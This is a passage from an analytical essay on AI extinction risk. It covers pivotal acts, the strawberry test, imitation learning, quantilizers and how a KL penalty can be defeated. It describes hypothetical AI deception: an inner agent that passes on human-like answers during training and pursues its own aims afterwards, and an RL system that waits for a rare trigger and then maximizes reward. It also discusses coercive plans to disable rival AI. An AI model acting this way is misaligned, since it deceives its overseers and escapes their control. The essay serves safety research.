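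Even so, many decisions about AI require at least a rough estimate of the risk. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing at almost any level of AI risk. But he also says that people should not shut AI development down, because they would lose its benefits in order to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That advice makes sense only if the catastrophe is unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh it, so he is relying on an estimate even though he doesn't give a number.

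A rough calculation shows how the case for delaying advanced AI can depend on the estimated risk of extinction. Suppose that a ten-year delay would lead to ten million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than are lost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should support the delay only if it would remove more than about a third of the risk. For someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent, removing slightly more than an eightieth of the risk would be enough.

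## Why a safe but weak system does not reach the goal

In points 5 to 9 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people who build only weak, safe AI do not prevent disaster, because others can still build a powerful AI that kills everyone. He concludes that somebody will have to use a powerful and dangerous system to stop everyone else. Several researchers who share much of his fear of AI think that acting on this conclusion would make things worse.

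### Passively safe systems and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky uses a sponge as an example of a passively safe object. Building a sponge does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He says people keep proposing to use AI only for some task that seems safe. Sometimes the task turns out to require a dangerous level of ability. More often the task really is safe, but doing it does not affect what anyone else builds.

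Soares wants a system that is both safe and relevant. He dislikes the term "AI safety" partly because people often take it to mean that humanity wins once somebody builds a harmless AGI, even a useless one. If a company's AGI met his low bar, Yudkowsky would first guess that the company had kept it too weak to be of much use.

Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must perform a *pivotal act*, a single large action, taken with an AI's help, that stops anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, since microscopic machines would have to find every chip in a very complicated world, which would make the AI's task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example because he thinks all the real candidates are too far outside respectable opinion to discuss, and because it only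 slightly overstates the power required. He also uses it as a quick test of other people's proposals, asking how they would align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He finds that either the proposed system couldn't do this or the proposal wouldn't make such a system easy to align.

People have looked for a *weak* pivotal act, one that an AI could perform while still weak enough to be passively safe. Yudkowsky says that none exists and that there is no reason to expect one. Rival developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. An AI that could stop the rivals would have to do things that those people were nowhere near working out for themselves, and he thinks no system that capable would be weak enough to be passively safe. He says that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool",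 but that another laboratory would still destroy the world.

He also doubts that developers could give an AI only the abilities that the act requires, because abilities carry over to other tasks. Any method that can drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. The builders would therefore be running a system that could kill everyone, and relying on its design to prevent that. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively keep it stable. The builders also could not practise the act, because somebody would notice the first failed attempt to burn every GPU.

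The car example is convincing for tasks that require the same skill, but it proves little about tasks that require different ones. AlphaZero plays Go better than any human but cannot drive a car. How far an AI's abilities can be separated depends on the act it has to perform. Burning every GPU means inventing new machines and running them all over the planet, which requires nearly every ability a dangerous AI would need, though another act might require fewer.

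Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website about alignment theory, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars does not count. One of its examples is using an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking per day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

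The definition is strict because almost any research can be connected to human survival by a long enough chain of possible effects. Someone with a grant for AI safety might write about self-driving cars putting truck drivers out of work. The job losses could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile to each other, which could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Every step is possible, but truckers' jobs are only one of thousands of influences on an arms race.

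### Two questions for every limited proposal

In a comment on the 2022 post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a defender of pivotal acts distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A project can be less likely to *cause* a bad outcome, or less likely to be *followed* by one. His example is the American drug regulator's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but he says the lack of testing did much more harm.

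The same distinction gives two questions to ask about any limited proposal, meaning a design or policy that avoids ruin only within a stated task, method or set of assumptions:

1. Does the system itself avoid ruin?
2. Does its existence or use lower the risk from everyone else's systems?

A sponge is safe, but it wouldn't stop other AI from killing everyone. An AI that burns every GPU would, if it worked, but nobody knows whether that AI would itself be safe. A proposal that includes a proof of safety but no account of what the system would be used for shows only that the system is safe, however good the proof is.

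### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky has a smaller test of whether people can control a powerful AI. They ask it to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. A weak system would fail because copying a strawberry that exactly is beyond present technology. Producing the strawberries, rather than something else the AI might have preferred, shows that its makers can direct it. Stopping afterwards shows that it accepts limits, or at least understands very well what people mean by doing nothing. An AI that cared only about the strawberries might keep checking them forever, or guard the plate against anyone who came near.

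"Nothing else" can't be literal, since the atoms have to come from somewhere. A defender of the test takes it to mean that the AI does not steer the wider world. People could put the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, for the AI to use. He thinks the task resembles the most promising pivotal acts in kind and difficulty. Even a perfect result would not change what other developers do, so the test covers only whether a system strong enough to matter is itself safe.

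One critic suspects that a well-aligned AI would fail the strawberry test, because an AI that cared about people would not stop acting while 1.8 of them died every second. Passing the test might therefore be harder than achieving the kind of alignment people need to survive. He thinks it would be far easier to build an AI that makes lots of dogs, since minds that care about dogs already exist, whereas no known mind wants to do one thing once and then stop. This is a good reason not to use the strawberry test as the standard for alignment. But if capable minds don't naturally stop after one task, that is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI to perform one pivotal act and then stop.

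Another critic would rather use the task of having a robot enter a stranger's house and make coffee. The defender replies that a far less intelligent machine could do this and that people could follow everything it did, so the task would miss what makes alignment hard. A third participant guesses that a thousand people working for a hundred years could copy the strawberry by trial and error, learning millions of small details. If he is right, some results that look superhuman mostly require a huge amount of ordinary work. That would weaken the claim that no safe system could do anything large enough, because many modest systems might be able to do ordinary work that people could check.

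### A calculation with several projects

Suppose six projects are building advanced AI. One is perfectly safe, and each of the other five has a 20 percent chance of causing ruin. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the risks are independent. Humanity avoids ruin only if all five dangerous projects go well.

| What the safe project does about the other five | Chance of avoiding ruin |
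|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8⁵, or about 33% |
| Shares results that halve their risk | 0.9⁵, or about 59% |
| Stops four of them | 80% |
| Stops all of them | 100% |

In the first row, the safe project does not change people's chances. Even if its builders proved that their system would never hurt anyone, those chances would still be one in three.

The table also helps explain why Yudkowsky would accept an AI with nearly a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Running a project that stops all the others is better than doing nothing as long as its own chance of causing ruin is below about 67 percent. If people could instead halve everyone's risk by sharing safety results, that limit drops to 41 percent. A risk of nearly 50 percent is therefore worth taking for someone who thinks the only alternatives are a pivotal act and a sponge, but not for someone who thinks modest help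 is available.

As with the four survival stories, the result depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. Suppose all five dangerous projects use the same method, which has a 20 percent chance of a fatal flaw. Either all of them cause ruin or none do, so people have an 80 percent chance of surviving without any help. Stopping four of the projects would then gain nothing, because the fifth would still have the flaw if the others did. Halving the chance of the flaw would raise the chance of survival to 90 percent. Real projects copy each other's methods but also differ in how careful they are, so their risks are probably partly independent.

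### The danger of planning a pivotal act

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that one project will probably cause it eventually if the world lets them all keep running. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first developer to build a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. His examples of force include hacking their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them and threatening them.

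He thinks such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organizations would stop cooperating with it, and as the team grew, its members would suspect one another of losing faith in the plan. Employees who left would tell competitors about it. Those competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company did build a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it at once, before others could defend themselves.

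Suppose, using the invented figures, that rivals learn of the plan and rush, raising each one's risk from 20 to 30 percent. If the plan then fails harmlessly, the chance of avoiding ruin is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The plan would need a 19 percent chance of stopping everybody to match doing nothing, and a 51 percent chance to match the project that halves everyone's risk.

Critch would rather have developers show neutral but influential outsiders what their systems can do. Before any company has AGI, it will probably have other abilities that these outsiders thought impossible or harmless, and seeing those abilities would let the outsiders help regulate the technology. He even favours giving humanity an emergency means of disabling hardware, such as electromagnetic pulses, if an AI gets out of control, but he objects to AI companies planning to build it.

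A commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organizations are not worried. Telling a frightened developer that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the developer can't persuade the United Nations. The commenter therefore thinks these people are pessimistic about institutions, rather than making the logical mistake Critch claims they are making. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Critch's account of how rivals would react, and the commenter says he agrees with Critch about those harms.

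Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that many institutions could together bring about a similar change. He imagines an "AI immune system" that includes a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design or install a part. He agrees with Yudkowsky that any act strong enough to reach the goal would be too strong to be safe, and sees this as a reason for nobody to attempt one alone.

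Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounds gentler than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example because he wanted to be frank that these things are frightening.

Commenters also pointed out that if the network fires on slight evidence, it will destroy harmless computers, perhaps in another country, but if it waits for strong evidence, a careful AI can avoid giving any. One commenter who works on secure hardware thought people were exaggerating how easily an AI could hack such a network, but even he wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any specific behaviour a machine could look for.

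Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many governments does not remove the coercion, but it lets people find the faults in one part of the network before they install the next. A company acting alone and in secret would lose that chance. Critch concedes that getting so many actors to cooperate would be very difficult, and he doesn't claim they will manage it.

### Whether many modest improvements could do the same work

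In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a critic proposes dropping the term "pivotal act". He compares AI to a nuclear power plant. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the reactor, but nobody makes power plants safe that way. Engineers add many layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. He expects most AI safety to come from similar work and from commercial pressure, since companies may find that well-aligned systems also perform better.

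A defender of pivotal acts replies that nobody can tell from general lessons about complex systems whether AI is an exception. He thinks AGI will destroy the world unless somebody uses new technology to stop it from spreading. The post's author is less sure that a single act is necessary, but warns that many plans that sound somewhat helpful may not add up to safety, even if people carry out all of them.

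Small improvements can add up. Five measures that each remove 13 percent of the remaining risk would together cut it in half. But the number of dangerous projects may grow. If the risk from each project is halved to 10 percent, the chance of avoiding ruin is 59 percent after five projects but only 12 percent after twenty. Arbital compares this to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. The dealing continues until someone turns up an ace, good or bad, or some other card that stops the game, so a card that slows the dealing by one percent doesn't change how the game ends.

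But the risk could fall with later projects. Suppose the first five projects carry a 10 percent risk each, the next five carry 5 percent each, and the risk keeps halving with every further five. The chance of avoiding ruin then never falls below about 35 percent, however many projects follow. So the critic can be right without any single decisive act, provided that safety improves faster than dangerous projects multiply. Nobody has shown that it will, and the defender could fairly ask what would make it keep improving.

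A safe project could also make other people's systems less able to kill. A commenter on Critch's first post suggests that a leading AI could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter other AIs by threatening to shut down any that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. He later admits that caution takes time, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one before it could do much of this.

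Delay is harder to classify. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply is that a delay does count if somebody has a plan for using it, so six years is enough if the plan would make people permanently safe by then. People who care mainly about those now alive can value delay even without such a plan, because it lets people live longer before any catastrophe.

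*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports what eight members of DeepMind's alignment team thought of Yudkowsky's list. Among the points they disagreed with most was the need for a pivotal act. They agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a small group would have to end it with one sudden action. They were divided on whether weak systems are insufficient, with some arguing that narrow AI could help people cooperate. One thought Yudkowsky had the politics nearly backwards, because only a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious AGI and most of the world would support not building it. These were personal opinions from eight people at one company, so they are better evidence of where specialists disagree than of who is right.

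### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that well-aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, none of which would have to be decisive alone. They could help with safety research, demonstrate convincingly what misaligned AI might do, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that a misaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

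Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky's examples are politically strange. In them, a laboratory gains enough power to overwhelm every army, then uses it only to enforce a limited policy such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading those governments to adopt the policy in the ordinary way would be an unusual success by historical standards, and Christiano agrees that the necessary cooperation has often failed in easier cases. But he gives persuasion a higher chance of success than Yudkowsky gives survival by any route.

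A commenter on Critch's post treats technical and political ability as partial substitutes. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would not need anyone's permission, and a leader who already ruled the world would not need an AI. Real plans need some of each, and the better the politics, the weaker the AI can be. This is a useful correction to the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because Yudkowsky assumes in arguing for it that rival developers will keep resisting. A system far too weak to stop them against their will might be strong enough to help governments that had already decided to stop them.

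Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems could help enough. In a late 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, he said that asking for a safely weak system to do a world-saving task is almost always like asking for water that isn't wet. He regards AI that does alignment research as an extreme case. Shah's suggested summary was that any AI whose help made a real difference would almost certainly already be dangerous.

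If AI improves smoothly, it will pass one level at which it can greatly reduce the risk from other people's systems and another at which it could kill everyone, but smooth progress does not determine which comes first. Christiano expects AI to become useful first, which would give people time to benefit from it. If it becomes dangerous first, smooth progress only lengthens the period in which people have dangerous systems and no remedy. The order may also depend on the job. A passively safe system could probably help inspectors check whether a data centre is obeying an agreed limit, but it could not invent machines to destroy every GPU on Earth.

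## Keeping an AI close to what people would do

Developers could try to keep an AI's actions close to those of people who would never kill everyone, instead of keeping the AI weak. Two proposals do this with a *base distribution*, which is the set of actions a trusted person might take and the probability of each. An imitator draws its actions from the whole base distribution, while a quantilizer draws only from the part that scores best on some task. Neither needs a complete description of human values, because both use the person's behaviour instead.

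### What an ideal imitator computes

Developers train an imitator on records of what people did in many situations. For each situation, it assigns a probability to every possible next action, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the action the person took. To act, it picks an action at random with those probabilities. If a shop assistant would grant a certain refund 70 percent of the time and ask for the receipt the other 30 percent, so would a perfect imitator. Training never rewards an imitator for how things turn out.

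The ideal imitator in the theoretical work considers every model of the person that a computer could run. It starts by giving simpler models more weight, raises the weight of models that predicted the person's past actions well, and takes a weighted average of the predictions. Suppose only two models of the shop assistant are left, with weights of 90 and 10 percent, and their predicted chances of a refund are 80 and 30 percent. The imitator grants the refund 75 percent of the time. No real computer could consider every model, but researchers can prove things about the ideal that they can't prove about a neural network.

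*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would very likely not kill everyone. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and training pushes the system towards good imitation.

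An imitator's chance of causing ruin depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a person has a one in a billion chance of causing ruin over a whole project, and the imitator's probability for any outcome is within one in a million of the person's. The imitator's chance of ruin could then be about one in a million, a thousand times the person's. Tests mostly measure accuracy on common actions, so an imitator could pass them all and still be badly wrong about something this rare. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. But the imitator in that proof can ask the person what to do.

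A commenter under a forum copy of Cohen and Hutter's paper agrees with their conclusion but finds the argument weak. He argues that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do if they could. Another participant replied that few people would want to, since somebody with $10 million has little reason to take great risks to reach $10 trillion. The first commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent. He thinks imitators are safe because they will not have godlike powers, and warns against relying on that weakness in the long run.

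He is right about the first half of the argument. The second half, that hardly anyone in total control would let humanity die out, matters more for notkilleveryoneism and still seems plausible. But dictators with much less power have killed millions of people, so it matters a lot who the imitator copies.

The number of copies also matters. A company could run a million imitators at many times human speed, and no person has ever been in that position. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organization LawZero, warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. Imitators get human-like drives from the people they imitate, and running them in large numbers might give them some of the superhuman capabilities.

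### Six arguments that an imitator would kill everyone anyway

Cohen and Hutter answer six opposing arguments. In most of these, part of the imitator develops its own aim and takes control of the output. Cohen and Hutter rewrote all six, sometimes filling gaps in blog posts or a single tweet, so the versions they answer are partly their own.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the imitator that makes those decisions would have accurate prediction as its goal, and might seize the world's resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this goal is very short-term, and that the part's decisions have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation in progress. It may have a lot of information about Earth, because it has to predict people who live there, but it has no evidence that its own choices can change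 Earth. A theory that its choices can change Earth would be more complicated than a theory that they can't, and no more accurate.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". An AI trained to imitate people might settle on the simpler idea, and the best possible way to do almost anything begins with taking over the world. But no human has ever behaved like that. Spending hours on the wording of a paper is clearly different from taking over the world to make sure the paper is good, and an AI clever enough to take over could surely tell the difference.

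The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligence. It then continues the story, in which the superintelligence kills everyone. Branwen thought this only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors can describe a machine taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would take over the real one, so an accurate imitation of such an author can't either. Their argument rules out a superhuman plan, but the imitator could still do ordinary harm if somebody has connected its output to an email account.

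In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a human making plans must itself be able to plan, and that a planner would discover the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter reply that simulating a plan doesn't carry it out. An imitator might work out which emails and payments would get some computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. The imitator uses its planning ability only to predict what a person would do next, and people are rather lazy planners.

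The two arguments that remain are harder to answer. Christiano's 2016 argument concerns the ideal imitator, which considers every possible explanation of its data. Some of those explanations contain universes with intelligent beings in them. The beings might realize that an imitator somewhere is considering universes like theirs. They could then broadcast data that matches human behaviour so far, so that the imitator gives their universe some weight. At a crucial moment, they would broadcast a false prediction that led people to build an AI serving the beings' interests.

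This sounds absurd, but an ideal imitator might give it serious weight, because such an imitator favors short explanations and the ordinary explanation of the data is long. That explanation has to specify the laws of physics and then where in the universe the data comes from. "Intelligent beings pursue their interests" may be fairly short by comparison.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would also have to pick Earth out of all the worlds important enough to be worth influencing. A shorter explanation, without the beings, is that the data comes from an important world and that this world is Earth. If describing the beings takes 30 extra bits, the ideal imitator gives the theory with the beings about a billionth of the weight of the shorter one. Cohen and Hutter add that if the theory with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives.

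This is a good answer, but it assumes that one can define an "important" world more briefly than one can describe beings who look for such worlds, which Cohen and Hutter assert without proving. Christiano thinks only that his argument might be correct. And a theory with a billionth of the weight keeps that weight until the moment of betrayal, because until then it makes the same predictions as its rival. But an imitator that picks actions at random would almost never act on that theory.

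The last argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns real neural networks. Training might produce a network in which one part computes what a human would do and another part, an agent with its own aims, decides whether to pass on the answer. The agent would pass on the human answer throughout training, so that training did not change it, and pursue its own aims afterwards, like the patient, untrustworthy AI in Yudkowsky's argument about testing.

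Cohen and Hutter first question how the agent would come to understand its situation. Whether training keeps the agent depends only on its contribution to the next prediction, so it has no use for the idea that it will still exist after the next adjustment, or that it is a particular object on a computer on Earth.

Cohen and Hutter then argue that training would gradually remove the agent. During training, the agent is useful only for approving the human answer, which they say a rock could do. The network would predict people better if training used the agent's connections for other tasks, such as spotting exceptions. An agent that can only approve or not approve can't steer the many small adjustments that training makes to it. Even if the two parts share connections, the agent's abilities should decay from disuse. Similarly, a network that learned to name both the subject of a picture and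 the performer of a song would gradually forget the songs if its developers kept training it only on pictures.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. It does show that training to imitate gives such an agent no support, unlike many other kinds of training. But it doesn't show how quickly the agent would disappear, and developers may stop training before that happens. Cohen and Hutter also note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve AIs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They consider such AIs a real extinction threat if they are competent enough and plan over the long term, and want governments to restrict them but not imitators.

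### Choosing from the best of what people would do

An imitator is only as useful as the person it copies. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015), and she presented it at a conference workshop in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by their expected performance on a given task, keeps the best fraction, called *q*, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best one percent of what the person might do. With q = 1, it is an imitator, and as q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the person could conceivably take.

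This design is meant to be safe even when the score is badly chosen. MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to reduce cancer rates by making people die of something else first. This plan would score well, but hardly any human researcher would carry it out, so it makes up only a tiny part of the base distribution and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this could cause. Let D(a) be the probability that the person takes action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. (If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) So for every action,

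Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action *a* would do, where c(a) is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm and the sum on the right is the person's, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the person's. If c(a) is one for actions that cause ruin and zero for all others, expected harm is the chance of ruin.

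The proof doesn't use the score, so the limit holds even if the score leaves out everything the designers care about, and it covers harms they never thought of. Taylor also showed that no other method that guarantees this limit can get a higher expected score. The limit forbids raising any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so the best a method can do is raise the probability of the top-scoring actions by exactly that factor.

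Suppose the trusted person has a one in a million chance of causing ruin with each action. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times that, or one in ten thousand. It reaches this maximum if all the ruinous actions are among the best-scoring one percent, as someone who believes in instrumental convergence would expect. The table gives the chance of ruin if every action carries the maximum risk and the actions are independent.

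| q | Chance of ruin per action | Chance of ruin over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

An AI that millions of people use would take 10,000 actions in seconds. Even an imitator would be too dangerous at that rate if the person's chance of causing ruin really were one in a million per action. (For ordinary office work it is surely far lower.)

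### What a smaller q can buy

The limit also helps show which tasks a quantilizer could do safely. Suppose a person would find a working solution once in a hundred attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a score that recognizes solutions would find one every time, with a chance of ruin of at most one in ten thousand. If the person would succeed only once in a million attempts, q has to be one in a million, and the limit on the chance of ruin rises to 100 percent. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tasks where a person is much more likely to succeed by luck than to cause ruin. A person has almost no chance of typing out a design for machines that destroy every GPU on Earth, so a quantilizer would not produce one at any safe value of q.

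MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions, and the problem is worse than the table shows, because steps that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm. If a disaster takes six steps, and the person would take each one once in a hundred times, the person would take all six about once in a trillion times. But if each step makes up the top one percent when its turn comes, the quantilizer takes all six and is certain to cause the disaster. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps avoids this, since no plan can then become more than 100 times more likely than it was for the person. But the person's chance of causing ruin over the whole plan can then also grow 100 times. For a plan with 10,000 steps, that chance was already one percent in the table, so the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of causing ruin is again close to 100 percent.

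The proof also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined scores that leave out benefits too. A person's actions might have large unseen harms that are canceled out by equally large unseen benefits. A quantilizer could multiply the harms by ten and lose the benefits. Carey proved that if both the harms and the benefits can be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

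He also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the score rewards the wrong thing. In one, the designers want a one-legged figure to hop forward, but the score rewards leaning, so a system that maximizes the score leans over and falls. The quantilizers, which learned from between 380 and 3,835 human attempts per game, did better than score-maximizers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theory gives a guarantee. A trained system only approximates a quantilizer, and these approximations evidently lost some of the benefit.

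A quantilizer might also hand its task to an AI that maximizes the score without restraint. MIRI answered in 2015 that people would find this bizarre, so the base distribution would make it very unlikely. That answer is less convincing now that programmers hand work to AI agents every day. A base distribution built from their behaviour would include starting an agent, and the quantilizer's guarantee would cover the agent's actions only to the extent that the programmer would have started that agent for that task.

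### A penalty for departing from an imitator

Both proposals need the base distribution, but developers have only an imitator's estimate of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between the two can defeat a safeguard AI companies already use.

The safeguard is used in *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a system tries things and is trained to repeat whatever earned a reward. Companies first train a language model to predict human text, then use RL to make it more useful. To keep it from doing strange things to earn reward, they subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty grows with the *KL divergence*, which measures how much more likely the new system is to take its actions than the original model was. If the new system always does something that the original model did once in a hundred times,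 the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has exactly this divergence from its base distribution.

An imitator can't be sure what the person it imitates would never do. Suppose the person would never take some action in an unfamiliar situation. With no record of that situation, the imitator gives the action a chance of one in a thousand and, left alone, would take it that often. An RL system that gets a high reward for the action can take it every time, with a penalty of only 6.9 for diverging from the imitator. Its divergence from the real person would be infinite.

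Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal imitator the penalty can stay small even if the system goes on to pursue reward for the rest of its existence. One can alter any model of the trusted person by adding an instruction to start maximizing reward the first time a certain event happens. Until that event, the original and altered models make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The ideal imitator gives the original more weight only because it is shorter. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the altered model has about 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight.

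An imitator would act on a possibility that remote about one time in 10³⁰. But an RL system can wait for the event and then follow the altered model every time. The total penalty for this is about 69, however many actions it takes afterwards, so over a million actions the penalty averages less than one ten-thousandth per action.

More training data hardly helps. It will include some simple events that had never happened before, but others remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out more slowly than any computable function can describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A very tight limit on the total penalty would still work, but it would also stop the system from becoming much more useful than the imitator.

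They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An RL system based on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, which Mixtral itself played, and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 over the whole conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, which was apparently more than the teacher could reliably get by talking. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, the predictive model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. When another AI model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the one with an allowance of 10 in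 85 percent of cases, and over the one with an allowance of 20 in 89 percent.

An allowance of 10 lets the system do in every conversation what the original model would do in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data. So the system, playing the teacher, stayed close to the original model but moved much further from the people that model had imitated.

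A silent teacher is harmless, and the researchers say that both the model and its training were too weak to test the full theory. They did not show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the proof relies on. But they did show that an RL system can find a simple, inhuman pattern that the imitator had not quite ruled out, and stay in it with almost no further penalty. They propose an imitator that rules out an action if any credible model of the person rules it out, and asks the person when too few actions are left. Nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently.

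The result also applies to quantilizers. Suppose a person has a one in a million chance of causing ruin with some action, but the imitator assigns that a probability of one in ten thousand because the situation is new. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing ruin is then at most one in a hundred.

### Whether either proposal would protect people from other AI

An accurate imitator of decent people would avoid ruin about as reliably as they do, as long as it has roughly their abilities and nobody runs it in overwhelming numbers. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to the frontier models of 2026, because companies train them far beyond imitation. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model was already an RL system penalized for diverging from a predictive model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are therefore not evidence that imitation is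 unsafe, and Cohen and Hutter's argument gives no reason to think such agents are safe.

An AI that imitates people also does little about the risk from AI that others build. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to be more capable than the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter made the same point earlier in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) and preferred a different design because it might outperform the person it learned from. Carey says in a 2019 forum post, *When to use quantilization*, that imitation could produce minds that think faster than people but not better.

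Fast human-level work would still be useful. A hundred thousand tireless imitators of good engineers could find security flaws, check other companies' systems and do safety research, which might reduce the risk from each rival project without stopping any of them. But any company that has an imitator can turn it into a more dangerous product by training it further with RL, which adds the abilities that imitation lacks and removes the guarantee. A company that declined would probably lose customers to those that did this. For imitation to protect people, somebody would have to stop everyone from adding this further training, and Cohen and Hutter say that governments will need to restrict long-term planning agents.

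Taylor's proof only limits a quantilizer's risk of ruin, and the limit protects us only if the base distribution is accurate, q is not too small and the system takes few actions. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Whether it could reduce the danger from other systems depends on finding a task that would be decisive and that a lucky human could do. Carey thought in 2019 that this was still an open question. Drafting an inspection agreement that rival governments would accept might be such a task, since a skilled diplomat could plausibly manage it once in a hundred attempts. But a quantilizer would need a scoring method that distinguished the good draft from the other ninety-nine, and the governments would still have to sign it.

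## Agents that ask for help before irreversible steps

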